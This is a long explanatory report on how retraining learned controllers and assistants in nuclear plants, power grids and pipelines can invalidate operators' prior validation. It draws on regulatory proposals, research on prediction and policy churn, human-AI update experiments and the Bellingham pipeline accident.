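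One proposal would let an owner use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how often accidents would occur, to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in accident frequency or equipment malfunctions. The owner would calculate how the change would affect the frequency of core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material. The model would have to cover the change fully, and the owner would have to maintain safety margins and independent layers of protection. The other six criteria would stay the same.

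An invented example shows how this might treat a retrained controller. Suppose that the voltage controller fails once in ten years, that retraining raises the chance of the crew failing to take over from 1 percent to 5 percent, and that one in 10,000 such failures leads to core damage. The increase in core damage frequency is then

$$0.1 \times (0.05 - 0.01) \times 0.0001 = 4 \times 10^{-7} \text{ per year}.$$

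The NRC's existing guide on risk-informed decisions, Regulatory Guide 1.174, classifies an increase in core damage frequency below one in a million per year as very small, and the increase here is less than half that. The plant's overall risk has barely changed, even though the crew is now five times as likely to fail. That may be a good reason to allow the update if core damage is the only concern, but it is no reason to believe that the crew's ISV result still holds.

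The owner would also have trouble estimating the numbers. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. The crew's 5 percent would be just as hard to establish, because it depends on how well the operators understand a version they have just received.

The other change concerns the computer models that owners use to analyse accidents. At present, an owner generally needs an amendment to adopt a new method, unless its results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved it for that use. Under the proposal, an owner could set up a programme for checking such models and quantifying their uncertainties. Once the NRC had approved the programme for a particular method, the owner could update that method without further approval. The NRC reasons that new data and computing power now let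 owners refine models much faster, so it should evaluate the process owners use to establish that a model is credible. It rejects a single generic process because methods and reactor designs differ too much.

This provision would not cover a voltage controller, which acts on the plant rather than analysing it. But the problem is much the same, since improvements arrive faster than anyone can review them one at a time. The NRC has also approved processes in human factors before. Its Standard Review Plan lets it certify a new reactor based on a detailed description of the human-factors design process, instead of a finished design, if the technology is changing so fast that the approved design could be obsolete before construction. The applicant can then delay the ISV but must still run it and meet criteria set in advance. An approved process for retraining that left out crew testing would go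 considerably further than this precedent.

In November 2026 the NRC also published draft revisions to its guidance on digital upgrades, part of which dates from a 2018 supplement. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), the draft removes wording that seemed to bar owners from using 50.59 for digital changes to the reactor protection system and to the system that starts emergency safety equipment, an impression the NRC says was mistaken. Comments are open until about December 20.

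The draft also clarifies that the supplement's qualitative assessment method is meant for software common cause failure, in which one flaw disables several pieces of equipment at once. But a retrained controller can surprise its operators even when its software has no flaw. If the revision encourages owners to make more digital changes under 50.59, NRC staff may examine fewer of them for effects on timing and workload. The owners' engineers would have to look for those effects during screening.

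## Which AI controllers run on grids and pipelines, and how do they change?

The voltage controller that its owner retrains every month is an invented example, and real controllers of this kind are at an early stage. Power companies use machine learning mostly to forecast demand and increasingly to advise operators. There is little evidence of learned software setting grid equipment without an operator's approval, and much of it comes from trials in eastern China. However, the engineers in those trials updated their software more than once a month, or recommended doing so.

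### Forecasting tools

Cremer, Kelly and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 110 experts from grid companies, suppliers and universities for *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks*. In 48 percent of responses, machine learning was already used to forecast demand and the output of small generators. The figure was between 5 and 9 percent for every other use in the survey, including grid monitoring, risk assessment and emergencies. All the respondents used or developed machine learning for grids, so adoption across the industry is probably lower.

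Retraining a forecasting model can change the advice operators get from other software, even though the model doesn't set any switches itself. Suppose a tool recommends rerouting power whenever tomorrow's forecast puts a line above 100 percent of its limit. The old model predicts 97 percent, so the tool recommends nothing. The company then retrains the model because many new solar parks have connected. For the same weather, the new version predicts 102 percent, and the tool, which nobody has changed, recommends opening a switch.

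Forecasting models also drift when demand changes or a season is unusual. Forecasting software is commercially available, so a supplier may retrain it rather than the grid operator. Cremer and colleagues want owners to plan for monitoring, retraining cycles and version tracking, but do not propose a fixed retraining interval. They expect that retraining on users' feedback may send a working product back to an earlier stage of testing.

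### Advisers to operators

TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has tested reinforcement learning as a way to relieve overloaded lines by changing how lines connect inside substations, which can reroute power. *Potential and challenges of AI-powered decision support for short-term system operations* (Viebahn, Naglic and colleagues, 2022) describes a test on seven substations, with about 200 ways to rearrange one substation and about 600,000 ways to rearrange three. On a simulated future day, the reinforcement learning agent removed all the overloads, while a program that chose the best single change at each step left some.

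GridOptions, the advisory tool that TenneT later put in its control room, uses search instead of a policy learned from data. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version for nine substations. This version starts with the next day's forecast and calculates the load on each line under the permitted arrangements. It discards arrangements that would overload a line, then combines the rest into plans for the whole day. Some plans keep loads lower, and others need less switching. Operators compare the plans and choose one. A fairly simple plan often reduces the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

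GridOptions has no policy to retrain, but TenneT still had to decide how often the tool's advice should change. New plans every day would have taken too long to compute and could have overwhelmed the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. In the first deployment, TenneT gave the tool a fixed shortlist of plans to check against each day's forecast. Its engineers use data from past days to look for better plans offline, and they update the shortlist less often, for example once a month, after evaluating the new plans with operators. This is close to the monthly schedule in the invented example, except that operators help to assess each change before it takes effect.

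For some tasks, an owner may not need a controller that learns. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds every plan that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. The objectives are how heavily the lines are loaded, how many extra connections are open, how often they change, and how long the grid stays out of its normal arrangement. On real TenneT data for a highly congested day, the method took less than three minutes once the load calculations were done. It also found plans with little switching and no overloads that an evolutionary search had missed. The method changes only when an engineer rewrites it, although its recommendations still depend on the forecast.

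NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found tools of this kind partly developed and operational at 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the US. But it considered the technology to be at an early stage and estimated that full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years.

The French transmission operator RTE has been working towards an AI assistant rather than a fully autonomous grid. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), RTE researchers Marot, Rozier and colleagues argued that only people could reasonably provide the coordination and accountability that running a grid requires. RTE and TenneT both take part in AI4REALNET, an EU-funded project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* proposes an assistant that learns from operators' actions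 and feedback. If it learned continuously, it would be learning in service, and its advice could change without anyone releasing a new version, even though a person still made every decision. This is a proposed design, not a description of how GridOptions works.

Chinese grid companies are introducing AI assistants on a large scale. China Daily (2025) reported that State Grid's subsidiary in Jiaxing was expanding its use of one called Qihang after a pilot in the city of Pinghu. A dispatcher at the company said it had cut the time needed to look up information by 30 percent. According to the state broadcaster CRI (2025), State Grid has also deployed its own large AI model, Guangming, at its headquarters and 27 provincial subsidiaries for uses that include grid operation. If many tools depend on one model, a new version could change the advice from all of them at once.

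### Controllers that act without asking

In November 2019, engineers installed a learned voltage controller in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu subsidiary. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes its test on the grid serving the city of Zhangjiagang, which had 45 substations and five power plants. Every five minutes, the controller took readings from the company's grid-management system and chose voltage settings for 12 generators. The goal was to reduce line losses while keeping voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 times the nominal value.

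Over six weeks that winter, 1,019 sets of readings showed voltages outside this range. A program calculated that the controller's settings would fully correct 1,014 of these cases and reduce the problem in the other five. Diao and colleagues describe these results as numerical simulations in a live control-centre environment. They mention a separate pilot, still under way in 2020, in which the controller's commands would switch equipment directly in a small zone. The simulations are therefore good evidence that the controller could find suitable settings for a real grid, but not that it had run one on its own.

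The team updated its models twice a week to keep them effective and prevent overfitting. Several training processes ran at the same time. Some trained models offline on stored readings, and another took the best offline model and continued training it online. The best-performing model then went into use. This schedule allowed about 12 version changes over the six weeks.

*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* describes a similar system in a provincial control centre in East China. The 2025 article recommends updating the model's training every day and calls it essential to keep adding samples that capture disturbances and major changes in the power system. The training data reflected changes in renewable output, demand, generation schedules and maintenance. In both projects, updates follow a calendar, so a new version can arrive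 even when nothing important has changed on the grid.

Suppose the eight crews from the earlier example work 12-hour shifts under these schedules. With two evenly spaced updates a week, each version is in use for seven shifts, so at least one crew never works with it. With daily updates, each version is in use for two shifts, so at least six crews never work with it.

Neither project clearly shows a controller learning in service. In Jiangsu, choosing the best model before each update amounts to releasing a new version. The East China system comes closer, because it periodically uses live readings to adjust the model in use. But during training a simulator calculates the effects of the model's actions, so the model learns from a simulation of current conditions, not from how the real grid responds. The researchers also tested the learned actions on top of the existing automatic voltage control,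 which was still running and could regulate voltage if the learned software failed, although perhaps less effectively.

A more recent pilot in Xinchang County, Zhejiang, uses reinforcement learning to regulate the local distribution grid and make better use of renewable energy, according to Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026). The company calls it a dispatch system, which can mean either software that sends commands or software that recommends them to a person.

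AI also influences the grid through customers. A virtual power plant coordinates many small generators, batteries and electricity users as if they were a single plant. Dialogue Earth describes one in Shanghai that used AI to help manage a cold snap. After receiving the forecast, it sent a manufacturer an instruction to use less electricity. Retraining the AI in such a system could change the demand that control-room operators see, even if their own software stayed the same.

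Researchers from RTE, the German operator 50Hertz, Britain's National Grid ESO and several universities developed *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard tasks for comparing learned controllers that exist only in simulation. They report that existing methods struggle with the complex dynamics and hard physical limits of real grids. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, also finds a significant gap between the usual test cases and real grids.

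### Pipelines and chemical plants

On a pipeline, leak-detection software compares measurements such as the flow into and out of the line and raises an alarm if they do not match. Other software searches for pump or compressor settings that deliver the required flow using less energy. It can show those settings to an operator or send them directly to the equipment. A company could switch between these modes by changing the software's permissions, without retraining it.

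A new pump, a different product or a change in temperature can alter what normal flow looks like, which gives the company a reason to retrain its leak detector. Suppose a learned detector raises an alarm when 2 percent of the flow is missing. After a new pump makes the readings noisier, the company retrains the detector to avoid false alarms, and the new version raises one only when 3 percent is missing. On a line carrying 1,000 cubic metres an hour, a leak of 25 cubic metres an hour would have set off the old version but not the new one. The detector controls nothing, but operators now have less reason to take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the line is intact.

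In early 2022, the Japanese company Yokogawa used reinforcement-learning software to control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. The trial is a useful comparison for grids and pipelines because it showed that a learned policy could directly control industrial equipment for weeks. But a distillation column is far more contained than a regional grid or a long pipeline, and 35 days is too short to show how crews would cope with repeated new versions.

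### The assistant for the US nuclear fleet

In August 2026, the US start-up Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which it developed with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute. It made NIVA available to plants that belong to these groups. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way for workers to use operating records and technical knowledge better and faster. NIVA answers questions and finds documents, but does not control plant equipment.

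The first release of Atomic Canyon's virtual assistant has two parts. One answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and the other searches records of past events at plants. Early users in a six-month pilot included Constellation, which operates 21 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026).

Robert Austin of the Electric Power Research Institute presented the pilot to the NRC in March. His slides, *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026), show a design based on retrieval-augmented generation, in which search software finds relevant documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. Atomic Canyon trained its search models on more than 53 million pages of NRC records. Power Magazine reports that the company's team realised it did not necessarily need a new large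 language model, because better nuclear search models could solve the problem. This suggests that another company's general-purpose model may write the answers, but does not prove it.

The owner of an assistant built this way may add documents, retrain the search model or replace the language model. If another company supplies the language model, that company may also decide when to withdraw an old version. Any of these changes could alter the answer to a question that a plant's staff have asked before. Because NIVA serves many plants, a single update could affect the advice at all of them.

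Such a change could affect a control room even if the assistant isn't installed there. Suppose an engineer asks about a vibrating pump. The search model finds a report about a worn bearing, so the assistant suggests checking the bearings first. After an update, the search model ranks a report about air in the pump's inlet higher, so the assistant suggests checking for air instead. Both answers could be accurate, but the engineer might give the control-room crew different instructions depending on the version. According to NEI Magazine, NIVA's answers include citations that staff can check. The engineer can use them to confirm that a report supports the advice, but not to tell whether the search missed a more relevant one.

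NIVA's next planned feature would bring it closer to operators' decisions. The developers are working on a troubleshooting assistant to help staff plan responses to degraded equipment or abnormal system conditions, with a pilot planned for late 2026. People would still decide whether to follow its plans, but if crews came to rely on them during a fault, an update to the assistant could change how those crews respond.

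## What does retraining change for the operator?

Before installing a retrained controller, its owner would normally compare its average score with that of the version it replaces. The score can stay the same or improve while the new version acts differently in many individual situations. Operators base their expectations on the controller's behavior in those situations, so comparing averages can miss the changes that matter most to them. Researchers have measured such changes mainly in chemistry models, video games, simulated robots and language models. The percentages may not apply to a power grid, but the changes come from how such software learns.

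### Equal scores from different decisions

Cormier and colleagues introduced the term prediction churn in 2016 for disagreement between two versions of a model trained for the same task. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured it on nine chemistry and materials science datasets, for tasks such as predicting whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network ten times, each time on a new random sample from the same training data, and compared every pair. Two networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, but they gave different answers in 8.0 to 21.8 percent of the test cases.

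A new version can change many answers while accuracy barely moves, because corrections and new errors offset each other in the average. Let $g$ be the share of cases that the new version corrects and $b$ the share that it newly gets wrong. For a yes-or-no question, accuracy changes by $g - b$, while churn, the share of answers that change, is $g + b$. On one of the datasets, the average difference in accuracy was 1.8 points and churn was 16.1 percent. A new version that gained 1.8 points with that much churn would have corrected about 9 percent of the cases and introduced errors in about 7 percent.

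A controller has even more room to differ, because several actions can be equally good. Grid Mind chose among 3,125 combinations of voltage settings (five levels for each of five generators), and more than one combination may clear the same violation. A retrained version could earn the same reward by raising the voltage at a different generator. Its performance would be no worse, but operators used to the old response would see an unfamiliar one.

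D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the underlying problem its name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training process is underspecified when many different models score about equally well on the available data. Chance, such as the random numbers the process starts from, then decides which model it produces. If a year of grid data contains hundreds of mild evenings and two ice storms, the controller's behavior in an ice storm barely affects its score. Two versions with nearly equal scores could agree on mild evenings but differ in an ice storm, when the crew has the least experience.

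AI assistants show the same pattern. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked successive versions of two small language models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if the difference exceeded the usual variation between answers. Llama 3.1 was 1.6 points more accurate than Llama 3 overall, but it did better on 11.0 percent of the questions and worse on 10.3 percent. It improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics. Qwen 3 gained 2.8 points over Qwen 2.5 but got worse in law, although a randomisation test showed that chance could have produced as many declines in that case.

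Asking each question only once would have missed 42 percent of the real changes in Llama, and a quarter of the changes it flagged would have been noise. A company comparing two versions of an assistant, or of a controller that chooses partly at random, therefore has to test each situation several times.

A model can change a lot even when its score improves only slightly. *MUSCLE* (2024) reports that language-model updates turned more right answers into wrong ones when the overall gain was smaller. If controllers behave similarly, a company that retrains monthly for modest gains could surprise its crews every month.

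### Policies that keep changing during training

In reinforcement learning, the policy also changes from moment to moment as it trains. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how much. For a situation $s$, they define the change from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ as

$$W(\pi, \pi' \mid s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi'(a \mid s)\right|,$$

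where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$. If both policies always take their highest-rated action, $W$ is 1 when that action changes and 0 when it doesn't. Averaged over many situations, it gives the share in which the two policies act differently. When $\pi$ is the version that crews validated and $\pi'$ is its replacement, this share is the decision disagreement between them.

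Schaul and colleagues trained two kinds of software to play Atari games. A single training update, which adjusts the software using one small batch of recorded experience, changed the preferred action in about 9 percent of situations for one kind and 6 percent for the other. They had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10 percent of situations. The median guess was 1,000, but one was enough in a typical run. Even late in training, when scores had stopped improving, each update changed the preferred action in about 5 percent of situations.

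The most likely cause of this churn is that a neural network uses the same set of numbers to determine its response to every situation. An update that corrects one response also slightly shifts the estimated values of actions in other situations, and when two actions have nearly equal values, a slight shift can reverse their order. A training method that widened the gaps between values reduced the churn, and replacing the deep network with a simple linear function greatly reduced it. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how the shifts compound, as changed value estimates alter the policy, which then affects the next estimates.

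An engineer who stopped training slightly later could therefore install a controller that has the same score but behaves noticeably differently. The 5 percent is not an estimate of the difference between two monthly versions. That difference could be larger or smaller, and later updates may reverse earlier changes.

Behaviour also differs between complete training runs. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on 18 simulated movement tasks, ten times each, and found large differences in behaviour despite high scores. In one task, a cheetah-like robot had to run. It started with a small hop after one training run, by walking after another, and with a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump after a third. Each is a workable way to start running, but someone who had learned to expect one would misjudge the others.

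### The experiment in which better software made the team worse

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure whether an update fits what users have learned. The shorter account, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describes the blue-square experiment in detail. Workers recruited online judged whether objects were defective in a game, with advice from an AI called Marvin. A player who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The player could instead choose "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing.

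The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so nobody could become good at the task itself. Players could only learn to tell from features such as shape, colour and size which objects Marvin got wrong. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time at first. At that rate, always accepting its advice earned nothing on average, just like always computing, so players could make money only by learning when to trust Marvin. Supervising a controller involves a similar choice, because taking over takes effort but misplaced trust can do much more harm.

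After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For one group, the errors still followed the same rule but occurred less often. Another group received the compatible update described earlier, whose errors all fit the old pattern, and the third received the incompatible update, which introduced a new kind of error.

The compatible update helped the team, but the incompatible one left the team worse off than if it had kept the old version of Marvin. Performance dropped after the incompatible update, then stabilised as players learned the new pattern.

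The payments explain why the loss could outweigh the gain. Take an extreme case, in which a player knows exactly when the old Marvin errs. The player accepts its advice on 80 percent of the objects and earns 3.2 cents a round on average. Now suppose that all the updated Marvin's errors, 15 percent of the objects, are ones it used to get right. The player still trusts it on the same 80 percent, of which 65 points are now right and 15 wrong, and earns

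$$0.65 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 0.2 \text{ cents a round}.$$

Once the player has fully learned the new pattern, the average rises to 3.4 cents. Compared with keeping the old Marvin, the player loses 3 cents in each round played with outdated expectations and gains only 0.2 cents in each informed round, so it takes 15 informed rounds to make up for one uninformed round. If incompatible updates kept arriving sooner than that, the player would never catch up, even though each version was more accurate than the last.

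To measure how well an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues defined a compatibility score. For an old model $h_1$ and a new model $h_2$, it is

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that } h_1 \text{ gets right}}.$$

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The researchers tested ordinary retraining by building models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first from 200 examples and then from 5,000. The later models were better at all three tasks, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, the new model got 60 percent of the old one's correct answers wrong. Adding a month of grid data is a much smaller change, so a monthly update would probably introduce fewer new errors than these scores suggest.

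The compatibility score would still miss some changes that matter in a control room. For example, the second version of the voltage controller acts at 0.98 of nominal voltage instead of 0.96. If engineers count both responses as correct, compatibility is a perfect 1, even though a crew used to the first version would now be wrong about when the controller acts. The owner therefore needs to know how often the new version acts differently, as well as how often it makes new mistakes.

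### How people respond to a new version

After every round, Marvin's players saw whether its answer was right. A control-room crew gets less useful feedback, because most of a controller's decisions are uneventful and a questionable one may have no visible consequence. Bansal and colleagues say drivers face a similar challenge when Tesla updates Autopilot wirelessly.

People also tend to revise their expectations too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who worked with an AI adjusted their estimate of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence warranted under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. A crew that updated the same way would lower its estimate of a controller's reliability from 95 percent to only about 90 when its experience justified 85. If the controller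 were retrained monthly, the next version could arrive before the crew had finished adjusting.

Asking operators whether they trust a retrained controller may be a poor way to predict when they would take over from it. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had people judge, with an AI's help, whether mushrooms were poisonous and whether borrowers would default. Partway through, the researchers changed the AI's explanations but kept its recommendations the same. Participants noticed the change. In the loan task, where they had some knowledge of their own, their stated trust rose or fell with how well the new explanations fitted that knowledge. But Wang and Yin found no reliable evidence that participants in either task followed the recommendations more or less often after the change.

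Showing people what has changed works better if the demonstration is well chosen. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied 280 people who corrected a simulated agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. After each round of corrections, the system proposed a new policy. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one, knowing an update could make the agent worse.

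When the new policy was worse overall, participants who had watched the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected chose the better policy only 42.0 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Participants who had watched both policies on a board where the scores differed most chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their demonstrations, so satisfaction was a poor guide to which demonstrations helped.

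Replaying a familiar afternoon with a retrained voltage controller could likewise reassure a crew without preparing it. Engineers would do better to search for the situations in which the old and new versions differ most and show those to the crew. Solomon and colleagues selected their boards by score, but a change in the controller's timing may not affect its score, so engineers would also have to include differences that barely affect the score.

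Bansal and colleagues, Wang and Yin, and Solomon and colleagues all tested people recruited online rather than professional operators. A crew that knows its grid may spot a strange action sooner, and Wang and Yin cite earlier research in which people with expertise adjusted their trust as an AI's performance changed. That advantage would be greatest for actions that make no sense on the grid, and much smaller for a sensible action that comes ten minutes later than it used to.

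### Training the next version to resemble the last

Engineers can make compatibility part of the training goal. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the loss $L$, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c D.$$

The term $D$ counts the new model's error only on cases that the old model got right, and the weight $\lambda_c$ sets how much those cases matter. In their tests, a moderate weight improved compatibility with little loss of performance, while a large weight reduced performance more. They also tried penalising every departure from the old model, but this pushed the new model to copy the old one's mistakes too. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailors the penalty to each user and often achieves a better balance between compatibility and accuracy, but eight crews sharing one controller would still have to accept a compromise.

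For language models, *MUSCLE* trains an add-on that reduces newly wrong answers by up to about 40 percent while mostly preserving the gain in performance. Prastalo and Jablonka reduced churn by 40 to 54 percent without losing accuracy by averaging five networks, each trained on a different random sample of the data, but this takes five times as much computing. Averaging networks trained on the same sample did not reduce churn consistently, because the variation came mainly from the choice of data.

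Hussing and colleagues developed a remedy for use in reinforcement learning. They study policies that choose action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's estimated long-term value. The temperature $\alpha$ controls how evenly the policy spreads its choices. They prove that, for a constant $\kappa$, a standard measure of the divergence between two runs' policies is at most $2\kappa$ if $\alpha$ is at least $D/\kappa$, where $D$ is the largest difference between the runs' value estimates.

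Two training runs might value the same two actions slightly differently, with the first giving action A 1.0 and action B 0.9, and the second giving the reverse. If each policy always takes the action with the higher value, they disagree every time. If each instead samples from a softmax at a temperature of 1, the first takes A 52.5 percent of the time and the second 47.5 percent, so they behave almost identically. But each then chooses almost at random, which makes the next action hard for an operator to predict.

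The practical method limits this problem by raising the temperature only where two value estimates within the same run disagree, and lowering it as they converge. Across the 18 tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold without lowering performance, although training took longer. The strictest setting lowered scores by roughly 5 percent with the more stable of two underlying algorithms and by more than 10 percent with the other. The average actions of different runs also moved closer together, so the improvement did not come from randomness alone. Every run learned the same unchanging task, but a monthly update also has new data, and some of the resulting changes are the reason for retraining.

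A company might instead try to warn its crews about the situations where the controller's behavior is most likely to change, starting with those in which the old version was unsure. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this idea on language models. They took pairs of questions that the old model had answered correctly, where the new model got one of the two wrong. They then checked whether the old model had been less confident about that one. Across five updates, it had been less confident in 74 to 84 percent of pairs on one multiple-choice test. On a programming test the figure was 44 to 64 percent, little better than chance.

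Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10 percent of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three examples they describe in detail produced a clear net gain, because reverting also discarded correct answers from the new model. If a control room used the same approach, crews would have to understand two controllers and know which one was acting.

### How much of a validation could one update undo?

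Decision disagreement can be used to bound how much worse crews could do with a new version, under the strong assumption that crews behave identically as long as the controller does. If the same crew runs the same scenario twice, once with the validated controller and once with its replacement, both runs are then identical until the two versions first act differently. If the versions never differ during the scenario, both runs end the same way.

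Let $p$ be the share of scenarios that crews fail with the validated version, $p'$ the share they fail with the new one, and $\delta$ the share in which the two versions differ at least once. Failures with the new version fall into two groups:

$$p' = P(\text{failure without a difference}) + P(\text{failure with a difference}).$$

Crews would also have failed the first group with the old version, so that group is at most $p$. The second group cannot be larger than the share of scenarios that contain a difference, which is $\delta$. Therefore

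$$p' \le p + \delta.$$

At one decision every 30 seconds, as in the earlier example, a one-hour scenario contains 120 decisions. If the new version disagrees with the old one on a fraction $q$ of decisions, independently each time, the share of scenarios with at least one difference is

$$\delta = 1 - (1-q)^{120}.$$

If the two versions disagree on 1 percent of decisions, $\delta$ is about 70 percent, and if they disagree on 0.1 percent, it is about 11 percent. To keep $\delta$ to 5 percent, they could disagree on no more than about one decision in 2,300.

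Even before retraining, the failure rate could be as high as 31 percent after a test in which all eight crews succeeded. At 0.1 percent disagreement between the old and new versions, the upper bound for the new version is a little over 42 percent. At 1 percent, it exceeds 100 percent, so the old test no longer limits how often crews might fail. The new version may still be safe, but showing that would require other evidence.

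### Where the calculation goes wrong

Disagreements rarely occur independently, because a controller that treats one reading differently will probably treat the next, similar reading differently too. At 1 percent disagreement, a one-hour scenario contains 1.2 differences on average. If they came in runs of 12, there would be one run for every ten scenarios, so about 10 percent of scenarios would contain a difference, compared with 70 percent if the differences were independent.

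Clustering can also make the result worse. In the chemistry tests, Prastalo and Jablonka used one extra retraining to rank cases by how likely their answers were to change. The top 30 percent of cases contained between 58 and 100 percent of the changes, depending on the dataset. If a controller's changes occur mostly in emergencies, a comparison based on ordinary operation will miss most of them. A new version could disagree with the old one on 0.1 percent of routine decisions but 2 percent of emergency decisions. About 91 percent of one-hour emergency scenarios would then contain a difference, compared with 11 percent at the routine rate. Validation scenarios consist largely of abnormal situations, so the owner has to measure disagreement in those.

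Most differences are probably harmless. For example, choosing 1.01 instead of 1.00 as a generator's voltage setting may not affect the crew. Let $h$ be the chance that a difference turns a success into a failure. The bound then becomes $p' \le p + \delta h$. If $h$ were 2 percent, a $\delta$ of 70 percent would add at most 1.4 percentage points to the failure rate. But $h$ depends on how people react to an action they did not expect, so engineers cannot estimate it by comparing the software alone. They would need to watch crews deal with at least some of the differences.

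The assumption about the crews is the least secure part. A crew that sees the controller do something strange on Monday may trust it less on Thursday, even when it acts exactly as the validated version would have. The crew might then take over unnecessarily and make a mistake. The bound would not cover this failure, because the two versions of the controller do not disagree in that scenario.

A crew that adapts well to the new version can cause the same problem. In the nuclear plant example, the crews validated a controller that acts at 0.98 and then got used to one that waits until 0.96. If a fault stops the controller from responding, both versions do nothing, so their disagreement is zero and the calculation predicts no increase in failures. But the crews have learned that it is normal for the controller to do nothing at 0.97, so they lose 10 of their 15 minutes of warning.

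## What happened when control software changed after operators had learned it?

In the experiments on software updates, people recruited online lost a few cents when a new version misled them. Accident investigations cover trained operators at real controls. The three accidents below involved a gasoline pipeline, an airliner and a research aircraft. In each, control software behaved in ways its operators were not prepared for.

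### Database work on a running pipeline

On June 10, 1999, an Olympic Pipe Line Company pipeline burst in Bellingham, Washington, and released about 237,000 gallons of gasoline into a creek. The gasoline caught fire about an hour and a half later. Two 10-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died.

Olympic's operators ran the line from a control centre using a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which displays pressures and flows and sends commands to distant pumps and valves. Shortly before 3 p.m., a colleague began adding two records for pump vibration data to the system's historical database. He was a pipeline operator on a special computing assignment and had no formal training on the SCADA software, which allowed him to work on the computer that was running the pipeline. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire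 in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002), error messages began to appear at about 3:10. He checked the new records, found nothing wrong and left without warning the operators.

The operator in charge of the line had 16 years' experience, simulator training and good appraisals, but none of this prepared him for a SCADA system that did not respond to his commands. He had also had to adapt to an earlier change largely by trial and error. Six months before the accident, Olympic had opened a terminal called Bayview on the line without developing procedures for the problems it caused or finishing its display screens. High pressure at Bayview closed an automatic valve at the terminal's inlet 41 times before the accident. Each time, the operators kept the pressure below the level that later burst the pipe and restarted the line without incident.

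The operators learned from these 41 closures that a closed valve at Bayview was a nuisance rather than an emergency. The closures were weaker evidence of safety than they may have seemed. Applying the earlier calculation for eight successful crews to 41 closures without a rupture rules out only rupture rates above about 7 percent per closure. That limit also holds only under similar conditions, and the SCADA system had not failed in this way before.

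At about 3:18 the operator switched the flow from one delivery point to another. Pressure rose, as it usually did, and he tried the usual remedy of starting a second pump further down the line, but the computer did not carry out the command. He phoned an electrician at another station and had him shut down a pump there, but pressure kept building and the Bayview valve closed. Just upstream of the valve, pressure went from 215 pounds per square inch at 3:27 to 1,494 a minute later, and the pipe burst. The backup computer was little help, because the system had automatically copied the new records to it.

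A supervisor then deleted the records, and the main computer recovered. With the supervisor's approval, the operator reopened the valve at 4:11 and restarted the line. At 4:29 the leak-detection software issued an alert, and 90 seconds later the operator sent a command to start another pump. He began closing the valves around the break at 4:32, after an Olympic employee on his way home had phoned to report a smell of gasoline. Olympic estimated that about a third of the spilled gasoline escaped during the restart.

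Nobody knows how the operator understood these events, because he declined to speak to the investigators. The NTSB thought he probably took the low pressure as a sign that the line was partly empty, which would have made the leak alert less believable.

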